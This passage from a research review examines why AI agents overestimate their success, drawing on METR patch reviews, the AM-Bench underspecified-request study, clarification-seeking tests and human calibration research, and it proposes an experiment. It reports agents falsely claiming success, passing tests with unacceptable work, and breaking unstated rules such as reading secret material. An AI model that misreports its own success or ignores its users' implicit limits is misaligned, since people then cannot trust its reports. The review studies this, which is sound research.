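Only part of the difference comes from the criterion. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught because these are failures by any reasonable standard. METR also didn't ask the agents for their confidence, so the study can't show whether the agents expected to satisfy the tests, the maintainers or both.

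A smaller comparison came out even worse for the agent. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches, and none was ready to accept. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | Share of the four passing patches |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% |
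| Formatting or type errors | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% |
| Main function wrong or missing | 25% |

METR estimated that the passing patches would take a person 26 minutes to fix on average. Four patches are too few to show how often passing work is acceptable. Even if half of such patches were acceptable, a sample of four would include no acceptable ones 6% of the time.

These projects document their standards well, and METR judged the tasks clear enough to solve without private information, so an agent could have learned much of what the reviewers wanted by reading the repository. An agent and a user can therefore differ over the criterion even when the user has written it down, if the agent doesn't look for it or doesn't treat it as part of the task.

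### Removing details from the request

Another way to isolate the effect of the criterion is to keep the intended task the same and remove information from the request. For each of 48 computer tasks in *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete version and six versions with something missing or ambiguous. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times with each of four agent programs, making 20,160 runs. Evaluators judged every run by the complete version's criterion.

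| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Success (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear rules (ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how an agent could be extremely overconfident if its criterion for success differs from the evaluator's. In one scheduling task, the complete request told the agent not to read secret material, and another version left this out. Across all the tasks, agents that weren't told the rules finished as often as agents that were, but every one that finished had broken a rule.

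The experiment didn't measure confidence, but if the agents' confidence had matched their 77% completion rate in both versions, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated with the complete request and overconfident by 77 points without the rules. Nearly all of the increase in overconfidence would have come from the criterion. The tasks included tools that broke the hidden rules, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary vague requests.

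A missing goal has a different effect, because the agent can see that something is missing. Agents often stopped to ask what the user wanted, and since nobody answered, most of these runs counted as failures. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering would have raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. An agent that stops to ask a question would probably not claim a high chance of success, so an obvious gap in the request might not increase overconfidence.

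*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) applies a similar design to operating computer systems. It varies how clearly the instruction states the user's intention, the target and the limits of the action, while keeping the system and the correct action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction was ambiguous about which target was meant. The study also scored the agents' actions, not their confidence.

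In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) collected predictions from people rather than AI agents. They had 72 participants write Python programs with ChatGPT, and everyone with the same task got the same short description. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", which the description didn't define. A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a basic template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest also had to specify edge cases, forbidden behavior, tie-breaking rules and conditions that must always hold.

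The participants then predicted how their code would do on 33 hidden tests. Without the detailed template, they overestimated its correctness by about 23 percentage points. Those who used the detailed template made 47% fewer errors on the tests and judged their code more cautiously. The basic template reduced errors by only 9%.

This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test, and it suggests that a clearer criterion reduces overconfidence. Better code would have narrowed the gap between predicted and actual success even if the predictions had stayed the same, but it wouldn't explain why the predictions became more cautious. However, the participants wrote the detailed criteria themselves, which made them think about what could go wrong. A reviewer told to look for bugs also thinks about what could go wrong, without learning anything new about what the user wants. Giving one group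 a finished specification would separate the effect of having clearer criteria from the effect of thinking about possible failures.

Removing details from a task can change its difficulty as well as the clarity of its success criterion. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements made models write worse code and give less consistent answers when asked repeatedly. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes 47 problems on which models consistently did better with less detail, sometimes because the removed words had led them to choose the wrong algorithm. An experiment on vagueness therefore has to measure how vagueness affects success instead of assuming that it makes tasks harder.

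### Whether models notice that a request is vague

An agent can lower its confidence for a vague request only if it recognizes the vagueness. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested this by removing details from half the requests in two simulated environments. In the shopping tasks, the researchers removed features such as color and material but kept the product type and price. In the household tasks, they removed the object or the place, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". Agents had to state how uncertain they were about the request separately from their confidence in the next action.

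GPT-5.1 flagged 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of its warnings were correct. In the shop, it flagged only about 10%, and 27% of its warnings were correct, although random warnings would have been right about half the time. The gaps in the shop may have been easier to miss because a shopping request without a color still looks complete. Three of the other four models also flagged a larger share of the incomplete requests in the household tasks, but GLM-4.7 flagged a larger share in the shop, at 83%.

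GPT-5.1 was overconfident in both environments, but the study's calibration charts combine complete and incomplete requests. Separate charts for each would show whether its confidence fell when details were missing, and by how much.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with short questions in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 clear questions with one correct answer, then removed enough context from each to make it unanswerable, so that the right response was to ask for clarification. They measured how well confidence would help a user reject bad responses, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.61 on the clear questions alone and 0.42 when the unanswerable ones were mixed in. All 16 methods of estimating confidence became less useful, so the models' uncertainty didn't rise enough on the unanswerable questions.

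Models' confidence responds to ambiguity to some extent. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarifying a question reduced a model's uncertainty most when the paper's method had identified ambiguity as the cause. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors better when it is known whether a question is ambiguous.

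*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that different readings of an ambiguous question can lead to the same answer, so agreement among repeated answers doesn't show that the question is clear.

### Evidence from people

People tend to judge themselves more favorably when the standard is vague. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, asked people to compare themselves with their peers on a set of traits. People rated themselves more favorably on more ambiguous traits, such as "sophisticated", which can describe many kinds of behavior, than on less ambiguous ones, such as "punctual", which describes few.

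In another of their experiments, some people listed their own criteria before rating themselves, and this didn't change their ratings. Ratings fell when people had to use a list somebody else had written. If agents behave the same way, asking them to state their own criteria won't make them less confident, but giving them the evaluator's criteria might.

These experiments measured how people compared themselves with others, not how well they predicted success at a task. People may also choose flattering definitions to feel good about themselves, and language models may not have that motive. A model could still interpret success favorably for a simpler reason. For example, it might define success by the work it knows how to do.

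Feedback can improve people's calibration when it is frequent and clear. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Feedback on bug fixes might therefore do little to improve the calibration of an agent's predictions about reports.

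### Which explanation fits best?

LifeEval varied only difficulty, so difficulty certainly affects overconfidence. But it can't explain the comparisons between test results and maintainers' judgments, because the patches were the same. Those comparisons show that a stricter criterion can add 20 to 35 points to measured overconfidence without any change in the agent, but not that a vague criterion makes an agent worse at judging its own work.

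Experimental evidence also supports the explanation that agents are overconfident because they can't check their work. When CAD agents had to measure their parts before claiming success, their false claims fell sharply, although the tasks and criteria stayed the same. The low rate of false success in telecom customer service would also fit this explanation, but telecom tasks differ from the others in several ways. Being unable to check could also explain some of the overconfidence in coding, since the reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could read the code but not run the tests.

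Checks and clear criteria often come together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A test suite, for example, both defines and measures success. But a check that measures the wrong thing can't resolve a difference between the agent's criterion and the user's. If a user stops work at four o'clock but doesn't say so in the request, an agent can confirm that its meeting times don't overlap and still fail by scheduling one at five.

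The evidence about training is less direct. Developers can easily reward accurate predictions when tests supply the outcome, but they rarely have such labels for reports or stories. Agents might be more overconfident about such work because they have had less correction on it. Michael and colleagues write that training on human preferences might also increase overconfidence if users prefer confident answers. None of the experiments above varied the feedback a model received in training, so they can't confirm either explanation.

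It is plausible that agents interpret vague criteria in their own favor, and results from Onagh and Nayebi and from Dunning and colleagues provide evidence that people do. The *AM-Bench* results show only that agents often proceed under an interpretation that differs from the user's. Researchers would also need to measure agents' predictions to show that vagueness makes them overconfident.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

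Researchers could give the same model the same tasks with either a clear or a vague criterion, and with or without a way to check its work. The check would show facts about the result, such as how many rows a table has or which files the agent changed, but not what the evaluator requires. The evaluator would apply the complete criterion with the same automatic checker in all four conditions, to keep label errors as similar as possible.

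A fifth group would get harder tasks with clear criteria, chosen so that agents succeed about as often as they do on the vague tasks. Every agent would predict its success before starting and again after finishing. On a random half of the attempts, it would also write down its own success criterion, so that judges could estimate its success by that criterion.

| Explanation | What the experiment should show |
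|---|---|
| The agent reads vague criteria favorably | Vague tasks produce more overconfidence than the equally difficult clear ones, mostly from the difference over the criterion |
| The agent has no way to check | Adding the check reduces overconfidence, even when the criterion is clear |
| Vague tasks are simply harder | Vague tasks and the harder clear ones produce about the same overconfidence |
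| Training gave no corrective feedback | No prediction, because all the groups use the same model |

To test the last explanation, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, giving only one the results of its attempts at judged tasks, and then compare their predictions on new tasks of the same kind.

The result to analyze for each attempt is the confidence minus the outcome, $c - y$, whose average is the agent's overconfidence. If its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.5, the number of independent attempts per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ of 15 points, at the usual 5% significance level, is

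$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.25}{0.15^2} \approx 174$$

A standard deviation of 0.5 is about right when confidence hardly varies and half the attempts succeed. Five groups would need about 870 attempts in total. Testing whether the check helps more with vague criteria than with clear ones would take about 348 attempts in each of the four main groups, because that comparison combines the random error of all four.

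The attempts also have to be independent, and ten attempts at one task are not. Using both versions of every task helps, because a hard task is usually hard in both. If $c - y$ had a correlation of 0.4 between the two versions, about 105 tasks with one attempt at each version would be enough to detect a 15-point difference. With the 48 tasks in *AM-Bench*, the same design could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points. Repeating each task several times would make smaller differences detectable, and a study that already repeats tasks would only need to add a request for the agent's success prediction.
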